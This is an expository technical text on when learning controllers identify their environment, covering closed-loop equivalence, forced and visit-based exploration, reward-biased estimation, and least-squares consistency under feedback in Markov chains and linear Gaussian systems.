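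The two-lever machine is a Markov chain with a single state. Pulling the left lever does not separate environments A and B, so the condition fails in both forms. Mete and colleagues call the condition highly restrictive because even simple bandits violate it.

### Closed-loop equivalence

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, asked what the estimate converges to without Mandl's condition. Let $\varphi_\theta$ be the policy that the controller follows when its estimate is $\theta$, and let $\theta^*$ be the true candidate. They proved that the estimate converges to some candidate $\hat\theta$ for which

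$$p_{\hat\theta}\big(s' \mid s, \varphi_{\hat\theta}(s)\big) = p_{\theta^*}\big(s' \mid s, \varphi_{\hat\theta}(s)\big) \quad \text{for all } s, s'.$$

The final estimate is correct about the actions the controller takes under it, but may be wrong about others. Engineers call a system together with its controller a closed loop, so they call $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$ closed-loop equivalent. In the terms used so far, they are on-policy equivalent for the policy $\varphi_{\hat\theta}$. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists other names for the resulting difficulty, including the dual control problem and the exploration-exploitation problem.

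A martingale argument gives a short proof. Let $R_t$ be the likelihood of a candidate $\theta$ divided by that of the truth, given the history before step $t$. For each step $k$, define the affinity

$$\rho_k = \sum_{s'} \sqrt{p_{\theta^*}(s' \mid s_k, a_k)\; p_{\theta}(s' \mid s_k, a_k)}.$$

This is the sum that appears in Kakutani's criterion. It equals 1 if the candidate agrees with the truth about action $a_k$ in state $s_k$, and is smaller otherwise. Given the history, the expected value of $\sqrt{R_t}$ after the next step is its current value times this factor. So $\sqrt{R_t}$ divided by the product of the affinities so far is a non-negative martingale under the true measure, and therefore converges to a finite limit. If the product goes to zero, so does $R_t$.

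With finitely many candidates, states and prescribed actions, all affinities below 1 lie below some fixed number $r < 1$. A candidate's ratio therefore goes to zero if the candidate differs from the truth at infinitely many steps, and eventually stops changing otherwise. The truth has a ratio of 1 throughout, so after some step only candidates with constant ratios can be the estimate, and the estimate settles. The controller then follows a single policy forever. If the chain keeps returning to every state under that policy, the final estimate must match the truth for every action the policy takes, because otherwise its ratio would go to zero.

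Suppose the two-lever machine is in environment A. The controller pulls right when its estimate is A and left when its estimate is B. It starts with a tie and breaks ties in favor of A. Each reward from the right lever multiplies the likelihood of A relative to B by 9, and each failure divides it by 9. The controller's estimate switches to B as soon as failures outnumber rewards by one, and the probability that this ever happens is $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$. From then on it pulls left, so it never gets the evidence that would make it switch back.

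The final estimate can understate the best possible reward but can't overstate it. The estimate is correct about the policy $\varphi_{\hat\theta}$, which is also the best policy under that estimate. The best reward under the estimate is therefore one the controller actually gets, so it can't exceed the best reward possible under the truth. Mete and colleagues describe this as a bias toward candidates with low optimal reward. A controller that overrates the right lever pulls it and discovers the mistake, which doesn't happen if it underrates the lever.

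### Forced exploration

The simplest remedy is to make the controller pull the right lever now and then, whatever its estimate. Suppose that at each step $t$, from step 2 on, it does so with probability $1/t$, independently of everything else. The chance of no forced pull from step $m$ to step $n$ is

$$\prod_{t=m}^{n}\Big(1 - \frac1t\Big) = \frac{m-1}{n},$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows. However late it is, another forced pull is still to come, so with probability one there are infinitely many. This is an instance of the second Borel–Cantelli lemma: if independent events have probabilities with an infinite sum, then with probability one infinitely many of them occur. Each right pull has an affinity of $2\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.6$. The product of the affinities therefore goes to zero, and the controller settles on A with probability one.

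The sum of $1/t$ grows slowly, so the expected number of forced pulls by step 1,000 is only about 6.5. Each adds 1.76 on average to the log odds of A, so together they add about 11.4, which corresponds to odds of about 90,000 to 1. But the number varies a lot, and one run in a thousand has no forced pulls in the first 1,000 steps. A forced pull eventually happens with probability one, but the expected wait for the first one is infinite.

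If the probability at step $t$ is $1/t^2$, the expected number of forced pulls over the whole infinite future is only 0.64. The chance that the controller never has to pull the right lever is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac{1}{t^2}\Big) = \frac12.$$

Waiting longer does not help, because if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events occur (the first Borel–Cantelli lemma).

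The bound on total prediction error also explains the difference. For a Bayesian agent that starts with a weight of 0.5 on A, the bound is 0.69, and each right pull adds 0.37 as long as the agent's forecast for that lever is 0.5. With forcing at rate $1/t$, an agent whose forecast stayed at 0.5 would exceed the bound by step 10, so the forecast has to improve. With rate $1/t^2$, the 0.64 forced pulls add only 0.24, so the forecast can stay wrong forever without violating the bound.

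Forcing loses some reward if B is true, because the right lever then yields 0.1 and the left one 0.5. With rate $1/t$, there are about 13 forced pulls in a million steps, at a total loss of about 5.4, so the loss per step goes to zero. A controller could avoid even this loss by experimenting for a fixed period and trusting its estimate afterwards, but it might then trust a wrong estimate permanently. After ten right pulls in environment A, there is a 0.16 percent chance that the results do not favor A over B, and no later evidence would correct the mistake. *Optimal Behavior is Easier to Learn than the Truth* (Ortner, 2016) makes the general point that an agent that identifies the model with error probability $\delta$ and acts on it forever has probability $\delta$ of never correcting a wrong model.

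Other agents never reduce the rate of forcing. In *Learning to Detect an Odd Restless Markov Arm with a Trembling Hand*, Karthik and Sundaresan (2021) consider a decision-maker who has to find the one arm of a bandit whose states follow a different Markov chain from the rest. The decision-maker has a "trembling hand": with a fixed probability, it samples a random arm instead of the intended one. The arms keep changing state when they are not being sampled, so the decision-maker has to remember how long ago it sampled each one, which gives the problem infinitely many states. Karthik and Sundaresan note that it is unclear whether Mandl's condition suffices in such problems. They prove that the estimates converge under two other assumptions, one about the transition probabilities and one about how smoothly the sampling rule depends on the estimate. A constant tremble does little harm here because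 the decision-maker is trying to identify an arm and stops sampling once it is confident, whereas a controller trying to maximize reward would lose a fixed share of it forever.

### Three alternatives to a fixed schedule

Doshi and Shreve (1980), in *Strong consistency of a modified maximum likelihood estimator for controlled Markov chains*, randomise the estimate instead of the action. At each step their controller picks at random among the candidates that nearly maximise the log likelihood and follows that candidate's policy. They prove that this identifies the true candidate under weaker conditions than any earlier ones, though Karthik and Sundaresan describe the gain over Mandl's condition as slight. In the two-lever machine, a controller that has come to favour B still pulls right whenever it picks A. It can pick A as long as the difference between the two log likelihoods is within the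 tolerance, and pulling left doesn't change that difference.

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, correct the bias toward low optimal reward directly, by adding a bonus for high optimal reward. Let $J(\theta)$ be the best average reward per step that is possible under candidate $\theta$. Their controller chooses the candidate that maximises

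$$\sum_{k<t} \ln p_\theta(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k) \;+\; t\,\lambda_t\, J(\theta).$$

Mete and colleagues explain that $\lambda_t$ must go to zero, but slowly enough that $t\lambda_t$ grows without limit. The growing bonus eventually makes up for any fixed deficit in likelihood, but it becomes negligible compared with evidence that accumulates at every step, so the controller can't keep using an optimistic candidate that its regular observations contradict.

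With $\lambda_t = (\ln t)/t$, for example, the bonus of A exceeds that of B by $0.4 \ln t$ in the two-lever machine. If the first right pull fails, A trails by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The controller pulls left until about step 243, when the bonus makes up the deficit, and then tries the right lever again. If that pull fails too, it tries again at about step 59,000. If B is true, the controller makes fewer than four right pulls on average in the first million steps, compared with the 13 forced pulls at rate $1/t$.

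Kumar and Becker prove that their controller performs as well in the long run as one that knows the transition probabilities. Mete and colleagues report that its estimate converges to the truth on average over time, but Kumar (1983), in *Simultaneous identification and adaptive control of unknown systems over finite parameter sets*, proves a weaker result for a broad class of systems: the limits of the estimate, in the same average sense, are closed-loop equivalent to the truth, and the policy converges to the set of optimal policies. Only the weaker result can hold in general. In the earlier example where the right lever gives a reward with probability 0.1 or 0.3, both candidates have an optimal reward of 0.5, so the bonus favors neither, and the controller has no reason ever to pull right.

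Mete and colleagues add a bonus of this kind to DreamerV3, a system that learns a model of its environment with neural networks and trains its policy inside that model. On a benchmark of Atari games, the average score rose from 97 to 153 percent of the human reference score. This is evidence that optimism helps performance, but it doesn't show whether the learned model converges.

Rajeev Agrawal (1991) kept forced exploration and studied how much of it a controller needs. On forced steps, the controller follows a fixed random policy and computes the maximum likelihood estimate from the resulting observations. Agrawal proves an exponential bound on the probability of a wrong estimate and uses it to set the rate of forcing. For the two-lever machine, the affinity gives such a bound: after $n$ right pulls, the chance that A is not ahead is at most $0.6^n$. If the controller schedules $4 \ln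 t$ right pulls by step $t$ (28 by step 1,000 and 55 by step 1,000,000), this chance is at most about $t^{-2}$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the expected number of steps with a wrong estimate is finite.

### An unknown transition table

In *Identification and adaptive control of Markov chains* (1982), Borkar and Varaiya extended their analysis from a finite list of parameters to a continuum, and to countably many states. Kumar and Lin's *Optimal adaptive controllers for unknown Markov chains* (1982) considered a controller that is given no information about the transition probabilities except which transitions are impossible.

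A Bayesian agent in this position can use a Dirichlet prior for each state and action, which extends the uniform prior over a coin's bias to more than two outcomes. Updating it requires only counting. Let $n(s,a)$ be the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $n(s,a,s')$ the number of those times that the next state was $s'$. If there are $S$ states and the agent starts with a uniform prior, its forecast is

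$$\hat p(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s') + 1}{n(s,a) + S}.$$

The posterior variance of $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is at most $1/\big(4(n(s,a)+S+1)\big)$.

Each individual table has prior probability zero, so a proof of convergence can't assume that the true table has positive prior probability. But if, with probability one, the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often, then the posterior converges to the true table with probability one, whatever that table is.

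To see why, suppose each state and action has an endless stack of cards, each bearing a next state drawn independently from $p(\cdot \mid s,a)$. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it turns over the top card of that stack and moves to the state on it. The resulting histories have the same probabilities as in the real chain. The agent chooses which stack to draw from, but it can't see a card before drawing it, so its choices don't affect what is in the stack. If the agent draws from a stack infinitely often, the proportion of drawn cards bearing $s'$ converges to $p(s' \mid s,a)$ by the law of large numbers, and so does the forecast. The posterior variance also goes to zero, and so does the posterior weight outside any small interval around the true value. Since the table has finitely many entries, the whole posterior converges if the agent draws from every stack infinitely often.

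The agent's choices can prevent convergence only if it stops drawing from a stack. The reward-maximising bandit agent did this when it quit an arm after a bad run, and it was left with an unrepresentative sample of cards. The condition on visits rules this out, and it does not require setting aside an exceptional set of truths, as Doob's theorem does.

The agent here learns the true environment itself, not just an equivalent one. Its predictions for any plan of $m$ steps also converge, since errors of at most $\delta$ per step add up to at most $m\delta$. In general, its predictions for the entire infinite future do not merge with the truth, for the same reason that the predictions of the observer who learns a coin's bias do not.

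### States that take several exploratory steps to reach

An agent has to reach a state before it can try an action there. For example, suppose an agent moves among three rooms in a row. In room 1 it can either stay or go on to room 2. In room 2 it can either go back to room 1 or go on to room 3, which leads back to room 1. Under the agent's current estimate, the best policy is to stay in room 1 and to return there from room 2. At step $t$ the agent explores with probability $1/t$ by going on instead.

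To reach room 3, the agent has to explore at two steps in a row. The probability that it explores at both steps $t$ and $t+1$ is $\frac{1}{t(t+1)}$. From step 2 on, these probabilities add up to one half. So the agent enters room 3 only finitely often, and the chance that it never enters is at least one half. The exploration rate that was sufficient for the two-lever machine is too low here, and the agent may never learn what room 3 offers.

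Exploring with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ would solve the problem for three rooms, since two exploratory steps in a row would then have probability about $1/t$. But with a fourth room at the end, the agent would need three in a row. That has probability about $t^{-3/2}$, so the sum would be finite again. To choose a rate this way, the agent has to know how far away the most remote state is.

The agent needs no such knowledge if its exploration rate depends on visits instead of time. Let it explore with probability $1/n$ on its $n$-th visit to a state, choosing at random among the actions that its estimate does not favor. If it visits a state infinitely often, then by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma it also explores there infinitely often. It then takes every action there infinitely often, provided that changes in the favored action are handled with care, for example by choosing among all the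 actions when it explores. Every state that one of these actions can lead to therefore gets infinitely many visits too. Since there are finitely many states, the agent visits at least one of them infinitely often, and repeating the argument shows that it does the same for every state it can reach from there. If it can get from any state to any other, the condition on visits holds.

Of $n$ visits to a state, only about $\ln n$ are exploratory, so the share of time the agent spends exploring tends to zero if it returns quickly from each excursion. Exploring so rarely also makes it slow to learn about remote states. In the three rooms, the agent visits room 2 about 14 times and room 3 about three times in a million steps. In a trillion steps, it visits room 2 about 28 times and room 3 about four times.

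### What recent consistency theorems assume about the data

Three papers from 2025 prove consistency results for agents that learn while they act, but differ in how much they assume about the agent's data.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees*, study a controller that plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, and then plans again. The set of possible parameters is countable, and the true one has positive prior weight $w(\mu)$. They prove that the posterior converges to the truth with probability one. The proof starts from the bound $\ln(1/w(\mu))$ on the total KL divergence, which implies that the controller's predictions become accurate along its trajectory. To get from accurate predictions to convergence of the posterior, they assume that the trajectory keeps returning, ever more closely, to certain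 combinations of state and control that together distinguish all the candidate parameters.

Li and colleagues use "separate" to mean that the candidates' predictions are linearly independent, so that no weighted combination of them cancels out at all these points. The posterior can converge under a weaker condition. For example, coins with biases of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 are not linearly independent, because 0.5 is the average of 0.4 and 0.6. But someone who keeps tossing one of the three will learn which one it is with probability one, because a hypothesis keeps its weight only if its own predictions match the data.

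A more serious limitation is that the theorem does not show that the controller produces such a trajectory. Li and colleagues offer the condition as a way to check particular controllers. A controller that brings the system to rest makes the condition harder to meet, because the trajectory then keeps returning to only one combination of state and control. Li and colleagues also suggest that a countable set can approximate a continuous one as closely as desired. But a true value between the points has no prior weight, and the theorem does not cover it.

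*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* concerns an agent that receives a bonus for information gain. The next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise. The paper proves that the bonus goes to zero in probability, but not with probability one. It uses Schwartz's theorem to show that the posterior concentrates, which requires assuming that the agent's data can distinguish the true function from the alternatives. It does not prove that pursuing the bonus produces such data. A vanishing bonus therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned the environment, since an agent that always pulls the left lever also eventually stops gaining information, even though it has never tried the other levers.

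The paper also gives a rate of convergence for data from passive or random sampling. If the unknown function has $d$ inputs and smoothness $\kappa$, the error after $n$ observations is of order $n^{-1/(2+d/\kappa)}$. With two inputs and a smoothness of 1, this is $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many observations. The theorem does not cover data that the agent selects, although the paper mentions cases in which active sampling is faster.

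*Data-Driven Non-Parametric Model Learning and Adaptive Control of MDPs with Borel spaces* (Mrani-Zentar and Yüksel, 2025) allows continuous states and actions, and does not assume that the transition probabilities follow a formula with a few unknown parameters. If the agent follows an exploration policy that meets certain conditions, Bayesian updating almost surely identifies the true transition probabilities to within any chosen tolerance. The agent can achieve nearly optimal average cost either by alternating between periods of exploration and exploitation, or by doing both at once with slightly randomised actions.

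To get this generality, Mrani-Zentar and Yüksel make the strong assumption that the distributions of the next state overlap by at least a fixed amount for any two combinations of state and action. The starting state therefore soon has little effect on the process. The three rooms violate this assumption, because staying in room 1 and going on to room 2 have no possible next state in common. The authors also acknowledge that their result gives no rate of convergence.

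### Optimal behavior without the true model

Ortner describes a problem in which an agent can learn to behave optimally but can't identify the true model. A "model" here is a rule that assigns each history to a state, rather than a table of probabilities. The rule is correct if the environment behaves like a Markov decision process on those states. A robot that plays chess from a video feed needs such a rule, because two different images may show the same position. The agent has several candidate rules, one of which is correct, and must also learn the rewards and transition probabilities.

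In Ortner's example there are four models and two actions. Models 1 and 2 differ only on the history in which the agent begins with the second action, and models 3 and 4 differ only on the one in which it begins with the first. An agent that begins with the first action can therefore never decide between models 1 and 2, and one that begins with the second can never decide between models 3 and 4. Any of the four could be the true model, so no learning method is sure to identify it. The condition on visits does not help, because the histories that distinguish the models can occur only at the start. Ortner adds that if two models differ on few enough histories, no statistical test can tell them apart even when those histories do occur.

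The agent's average reward can still approach the optimum. Ortner cites an algorithm by Maillard and colleagues that always uses the model that predicts the highest reward and rejects it if the actual rewards fall short of the prediction. The algorithm may use a false model indefinitely, as long as the rewards are as high as a correct model would predict. After $T$ steps, its total reward falls short of the optimal policy's by at most order $\sqrt{T}$, so the shortfall per step goes to zero. This bound requires finitely many states and bounded rewards, and it also depends on how long it takes to get from one state to another.

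The example shows that an agent cannot always find the true model, but it is consistent with the claim about equivalence. Once the agent takes the first action, models 1 and 2 assign the same states to every history that can still occur. With the same rewards and transition probabilities on those states, the environments they describe are fully equivalent from that history, so no later decision depends on which model is true.

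## A linear system with Gaussian noise under feedback control

Many systems that engineers control have no finite list of states. Take a heated room, where $y_t$ is the difference between the temperature at step $t$ and the desired one, and the input $u_t$ is the amount of heating above or below its usual level. The simplest model is

$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + b\,u_t + e_{t+1},$$

where the $e_t$ are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero. The coefficient $a$ determines how much of a deviation persists, and $b$ how strongly the heating acts. The controller knows the form of the equation but not $a$ and $b$, so it faces a continuum of candidate environments. It chooses each input by feedback, which means that $u_t$ may depend on everything it has seen so far.

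Larger models have the same structure:

$$y_t = \varphi_t^\top \theta + e_t.$$

The regressor $\varphi_t$ is a vector of past outputs and inputs, and $\theta$ is the vector of unknown coefficients. For the room, $\varphi_t = (y_{t-1}, u_{t-1})$ and $\theta = (a, b)$. The Bayesian proof of convergence takes only a few lines, even though there is a continuum of models and the controller's actions affect its data.

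### Least squares as a posterior mean

Give $\theta$ a normal prior with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $P_0$, and suppose the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is known. The posterior is then also normal, however the controller chose its inputs, because the policy's factors cancel in Bayes' rule. After $n$ observations its covariance $P_n$ and mean $\hat\theta_n$ satisfy

$$P_n^{-1} = P_0^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} M_n, \qquad M_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \varphi_t \varphi_t^\top, \qquad \hat\theta_n = P_n\Big(P_0^{-1} m + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^n \varphi_t y_t\Big).$$

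The same $\hat\theta_n$ minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} (y_t - \varphi_t^\top\theta)^2 + \sigma^2 (\theta - m)^\top P_0^{-1} (\theta - m).$$

The first term is the ordinary least-squares criterion, and the second penalises estimates for being far from the prior mean. So the Bayesian estimate is a regularised version of the least-squares estimate that engineers already use.

Sternby (1976), in *On Consistency for the Method of Least Squares Using Martingale Theory*, used this fact to prove convergence. The posterior means of $\theta$ and of each product $\theta_i\theta_j$ are expected values given the data so far, so they are martingales. Since the prior has finite second moments, these martingales converge with probability one, and therefore the posterior covariance $P_n$ converges to some limit $P_\infty$. This holds even if the feedback does not keep the system stable.

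If $P_\infty = 0$, the infinite history leaves no uncertainty about $\theta$, so the estimate converges to the true value. If $P_\infty$ is not zero, the final posterior is a normal distribution with positive variance in some direction, so the posterior probability that $\theta$ lies exactly at its mean is zero. With probability one, then, the estimate converges to the truth exactly when the posterior covariance shrinks to zero. If the posterior variance shrinks to zero in only some directions, the estimate still converges to the truth in those directions, so a controller can learn some combinations of the coefficients without learning others.

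Sternby also found what this requires of the data. The covariance shrinks to zero exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (w^\top \varphi_t)^2 = \infty \quad \text{for every fixed vector } w \neq 0,$$

or equivalently when the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix $M_n$ grows without bound.

His proof restricted either the form of the feedback or the starting values of the estimate. Rootzén and Sternby (1984), in *Consistency in Least Squares Estimation*, removed both restrictions. All normal priors with positive variance in every direction assign probability zero to the same sets of $\theta$, so convergence with probability one under one such prior implies convergence with probability one under the others. The controller can therefore start its calculation from any conventional values.

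### Two coefficients that constant feedback cannot separate

Suppose that $a = b = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, and that the controller always sets $u_t = -0.5\,y_t$. The room then follows

$$y_{t+1} = (a - 0.5\,b)\,y_t + e_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t + e_{t+1}.$$

The data determine only that $a - 0.5\,b = 0.5$. In the condition above, the vector $w = (0.5, 1)$ gives $w^\top\varphi_t = 0$ at every step. If the coefficients have independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1, the estimate converges to the point on this line closest to the origin, $a = 0.4$, $b = -0.2$. This model predicts the temperature as well as the true model does under the current feedback, but it implies that heating cools the room.

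Now let the controller add a small random amount to each input, $+s_t$ or $-s_t$ with equal chance. For the same vector $w$, the sum in the condition becomes $\sum s_t^2$. Once the controller has learned $a - 0.5\,b$, the posterior variance of $b$ is about $1/(1.25 + \sum s_t^2)$, which gives these standard deviations:

| Size of the added input, $s_t$ | After 10,000 steps | After a million steps | In the limit |
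|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0 |
| $t^{-1/4}$ | 0.07 | 0.022 | 0 |
| $t^{-1/2}$ | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |
| $t^{-1}$ | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The constant added input of 0.1 gives what control theorists call persistent excitation, a concept that Yao and Zhang (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limit of the Stochastic Gradient Identification Algorithm*, trace to Åström and Bohlin (1966). The regressors are persistently exciting if there are a window length $N$ and a number $\alpha > 0$ such that, for every $k$,

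$$\sum_{t=k}^{k+N-1} \varphi_t\varphi_t^\top \ge \alpha I.$$

Every window of $N$ steps then provides at least a fixed amount of information in every direction. Here, providing that information permanently raises the average squared deviation of the temperature by one percent. Under Sternby's weaker condition, the added input can fade as long as the sum of its squares is infinite.

A controller can also separate the coefficients without adding noise. Rootzén and Sternby show that if the estimate does not converge to the truth, the feedback must approach a fixed linear rule under which some combination $w^\top\varphi_t$ is zero. Alternating forever between two gains avoids this. With a gain of 0.5 the controller learns that $a - 0.5\,b = 0.5$, with a gain of 0.6 it learns that $a - 0.6\,b = 0.4$, and only $a = b = 1$ satisfies both equations. Nonlinear feedback also works, as does linear feedback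 that uses older outputs than the regressor contains.

How fast should an added input fade? Some controllers reduce it when their predictions become accurate, but the controller with the constant gain of 0.5 predicts accurately while believing that heating cools the room. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, tie it to the remaining uncertainty instead. If $p_t$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, their added noise has size

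$$\sigma_t = \sigma_0 \left(\frac{p_t}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

They prove that, with probability one, $\sigma_t$ and $p_t$ both go to zero and the estimate converges to the truth. Like visit-dependent exploration in a Markov chain, this rule slows down when learning does. Their theorem covers only stable systems with no noise besides what the controller adds. In their simulation, the system has six unknown coefficients and the ordinary input is a sum of two sine waves. Each wave can determine at most two coefficients, so without added noise at most four of the six can be determined and the estimate stays wrong.

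### Convergence for almost every system

The probability in these results covers both the noise and the draw of $\theta$ from the prior. In Sternby's words, convergence holds "for almost every realization for almost every system". As in Doob's theorem, the values of $\theta$ for which convergence fails have prior probability zero. If the prior is normal with positive variance in every direction, these values form a set of volume zero.

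Control theorists call this proof method Bayesian embedding. It treats a fixed $\theta$ as a draw from a normal prior, but the controller does not have to be Bayesian, since it only computes least-squares estimates.

Kumar used the method in *Convergence of adaptive control schemes using least-squares parameter estimates* (1990) to analyse several adaptive controllers, including the minimum-variance self-tuning regulator, which is designed only to keep the output near zero. For the room, the best gain is $a/b$, which leaves only noise in the output. Because $a$ and $b$ are unknown, the regulator uses the ratio of their estimates, $\hat a/\hat b$.

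A theorem of Rootzén and Sternby explains why this works. They prove that, whatever the feedback, the limit $\hat\theta_\infty$ of the estimates satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \big((\hat\theta_\infty - \theta)^\top \varphi_t\big)^2 < \infty \quad \text{with probability one.}$$

In the limit, the estimated model and the true one give the same predictions under the feedback in use, so they are closed-loop equivalent. The regulator chooses its gain so that the estimated model predicts an output of zero. If the gain converges, the true expected output must therefore also go to zero, so the gain's limit must be $a/b$. The regulator then learns this ratio and controls the room as well as possible, even if it never learns $a$ and $b$ separately.

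The exceptional set of volume zero can contain ordinary systems. *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (Pronzato, 2008) gives a family of examples. In a simple case, the output is $y_t = \theta_1 + \theta_2 u_t + e_t$, and the controller sets each input to the average of all previous outputs, starting from $u_1 = 0$. Suppose $\theta_1 = 0$ and $\theta_2 = 1$. The inputs vary enough for the posterior covariance to shrink to zero, but the estimate of $\theta_2$ converges to 0, so the posterior concentrates on a model in which the input has no effect.

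The error arises because the inputs depend on past noise. After a run of positive noise, the average of past outputs is high, so the next input is high. But the next noise term has mean zero, which is lower than the recent noise, so the output looks too low for its input and the fitted slope is too small. Usually the data accumulate fast enough to make this bias negligible. In this example, both the bias and the information about the slope grow like $\ln n$, so their ratio does not go to zero.

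### A condition that covers every system

Hu and Ljung (2008), in *New Convergence Results for the Least Squares Identification Algorithm*, recount that Ljung proved in 1976 that a finite list of candidates needs only a smallest eigenvalue of $M_n$ that grows without bound. Researchers generally believed that the same was true for a continuum, and several tried to prove it. Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, showed that it is false, with a counterexample on which Pronzato's is based, and found a condition that does suffice. If $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $M_n$, least squares converges to the true $\theta$ with probability one if

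$$\lambda_{\min} \to \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\ln \lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}} \to 0.$$

The theorem has no exceptional set. It also allows non-Gaussian noise, provided the noise has mean zero given the past and its conditional moments of some order above two stay bounded.

The logarithm comes from a sum over the observations. Hu and Ljung measure the squared error of the estimate with a weight proportional to the information in each direction. They show that noise raises this weighted error by at most the order of

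$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\det P_t^{-1} - \det P_{t-1}^{-1}}{\det P_t^{-1}} \;\le\; \ln \frac{\det P_n^{-1}}{\det P_0^{-1}},$$

where each term on the left is the share of the new determinant that comes from the latest observation. The right side is of order $\ln\lambda_{\max}$. The weighted error is at least about $\lambda_{\min}$ times the ordinary squared error, so the squared error is at most of order $\ln\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$. With persistent excitation and bounded regressors, this is $(\ln n)/n$.

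In the heated room, an added input of size $t^{-1/4}$ meets the condition, because $\lambda_{\min}$ then grows like $\sqrt n$. With an added input of size $t^{-1/2}$, $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\ln\lambda_{\max}$ both grow like $\ln n$, so the condition narrowly fails. The estimate still converges in this second case, because the added input is independent of the system's noise.

Lai and Wei's condition is not necessary for convergence, although they described it as "in some sense the weakest possible". *A Note on an Estimation Problem in Models with Adaptive Learning* (Christopeit and Massmann, 2013) studies an economic model in which people forecast a price from past prices and the forecast influences the next price. In one version the forecast is the average of past prices, which is the same feedback as in Pronzato's example. The condition fails both for slopes below one half and for a slope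 of 1 with a zero intercept, but least squares converges to the truth only in the first case. In both cases $\lambda_{\min}$ grows like $\ln n$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ like $n$, so no condition based only on these growth rates can distinguish them.

The stochastic gradient method is cruder than least squares and needs much more excitation. It corrects its estimate a little after each observation and does not store a covariance matrix. Yao and Zhang prove that it converges if the ratio $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ grows no faster than $(\ln r_n)^{\alpha}$ for some $\alpha < 1$, where $r_n$ is one plus the sum of the squared lengths of the regressors. There are counterexamples for $\alpha > 1$. Least squares converges if the ratio grows more slowly than $r_n/\ln r_n$.

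Bayesian embedding requires a weaker condition than Lai and Wei's, but its guarantee does not cover the exceptional set. Pronzato gives the self-tuning regulator as an example. Optimal control makes $\theta^\top\varphi_t$ zero, so the regressors carry no information in the direction of $\theta$, and an analysis that must hold for every $\theta$ requires added perturbations. Kumar used embedding to prove that the regulator succeeds without them.

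### Optimal control without full identification

The self-tuning regulator works because its target is an output of zero. For other goals, closed-loop equivalence does not guarantee good control. Suppose the controller wants to minimise the long-run average of $y_t^2 + u_t^2$, so that heating is penalised too. In the room with $a = b = 1$, the best gain is 0.618, which gives an average of 1.618. But a controller that estimates $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$ will choose a gain of 0.5. Under that gain, the estimated model and the true one both predict $0.5\,y_t$ for the next output, so the data never contradict the estimate, and the average stays at 1.667, three percent above the minimum.

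Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, correct this by adding a term to the least-squares criterion. If $J(a,b)$ is the lowest cost possible in a model with coefficients $a$ and $b$, their controller chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{t<n} (y_{t+1} - a\,y_t - b\,u_t)^2 + \mu_n\, J(a,b),$$

where $\mu_n$ grows without bound but more slowly than $\ln n$. This carries over to linear systems the reward bonus that Kumar and Becker introduced for Markov chains.

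Every model on the line $a - 0.5\,b = 0.5$ fits the data from a gain of 0.5 equally well, and that gain has a cost of 1.667 in each. Every model on the line except $(0.8, 0.6)$ has another gain with a lower cost, so $(0.8, 0.6)$ has the highest $J$ and the added term pushes the estimate away from it. For example, the model $(1.5, 2)$ has $J = 1.48$ and an optimal gain of 0.64. Using that gain produces data that distinguish $(1.5, 2)$ from the truth.

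The proof is harder for a continuum of models than for a finite list, because false models can fit the data better than the truth by an unbounded amount. Campi and Kumar use Bayesian embedding to get around this. Outside a set of volume zero, the least-squares estimate converges to the truth in every direction in which information keeps accumulating. They build a comparison model that takes its coefficients from least squares in those directions and from the truth in the others. This model converges to the truth and fits the data only a bounded amount worse than the best possible.

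It follows that the estimated optimal cost does not stay above the true optimum. They also prove that the estimate correctly predicts the effect of its own feedback, except at a number of steps that grows no faster than $\mu_n$. Outside these exceptions, the predicted cost is close to the cost of using the same gain in the real system, which can't be below the true optimum. Both costs must therefore be close to the optimum, and since only one gain is optimal, the controller's gain is close to it. The long-run average cost equals the optimum with probability one, although the estimate of $(a,b)$ need not converge to the truth.

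The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, a fully observed state and a known bounded region that contains the true coefficients. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) notes that later work calls the same approach "optimism in the face of uncertainty" or "bet on the best". *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for High Dimensional Linear Quadratic Systems* (2013) reports a finite-time version in which the total excess cost after $T$ steps is at most of order $\sqrt T$, with a constant that grows very fast with the system's dimension.

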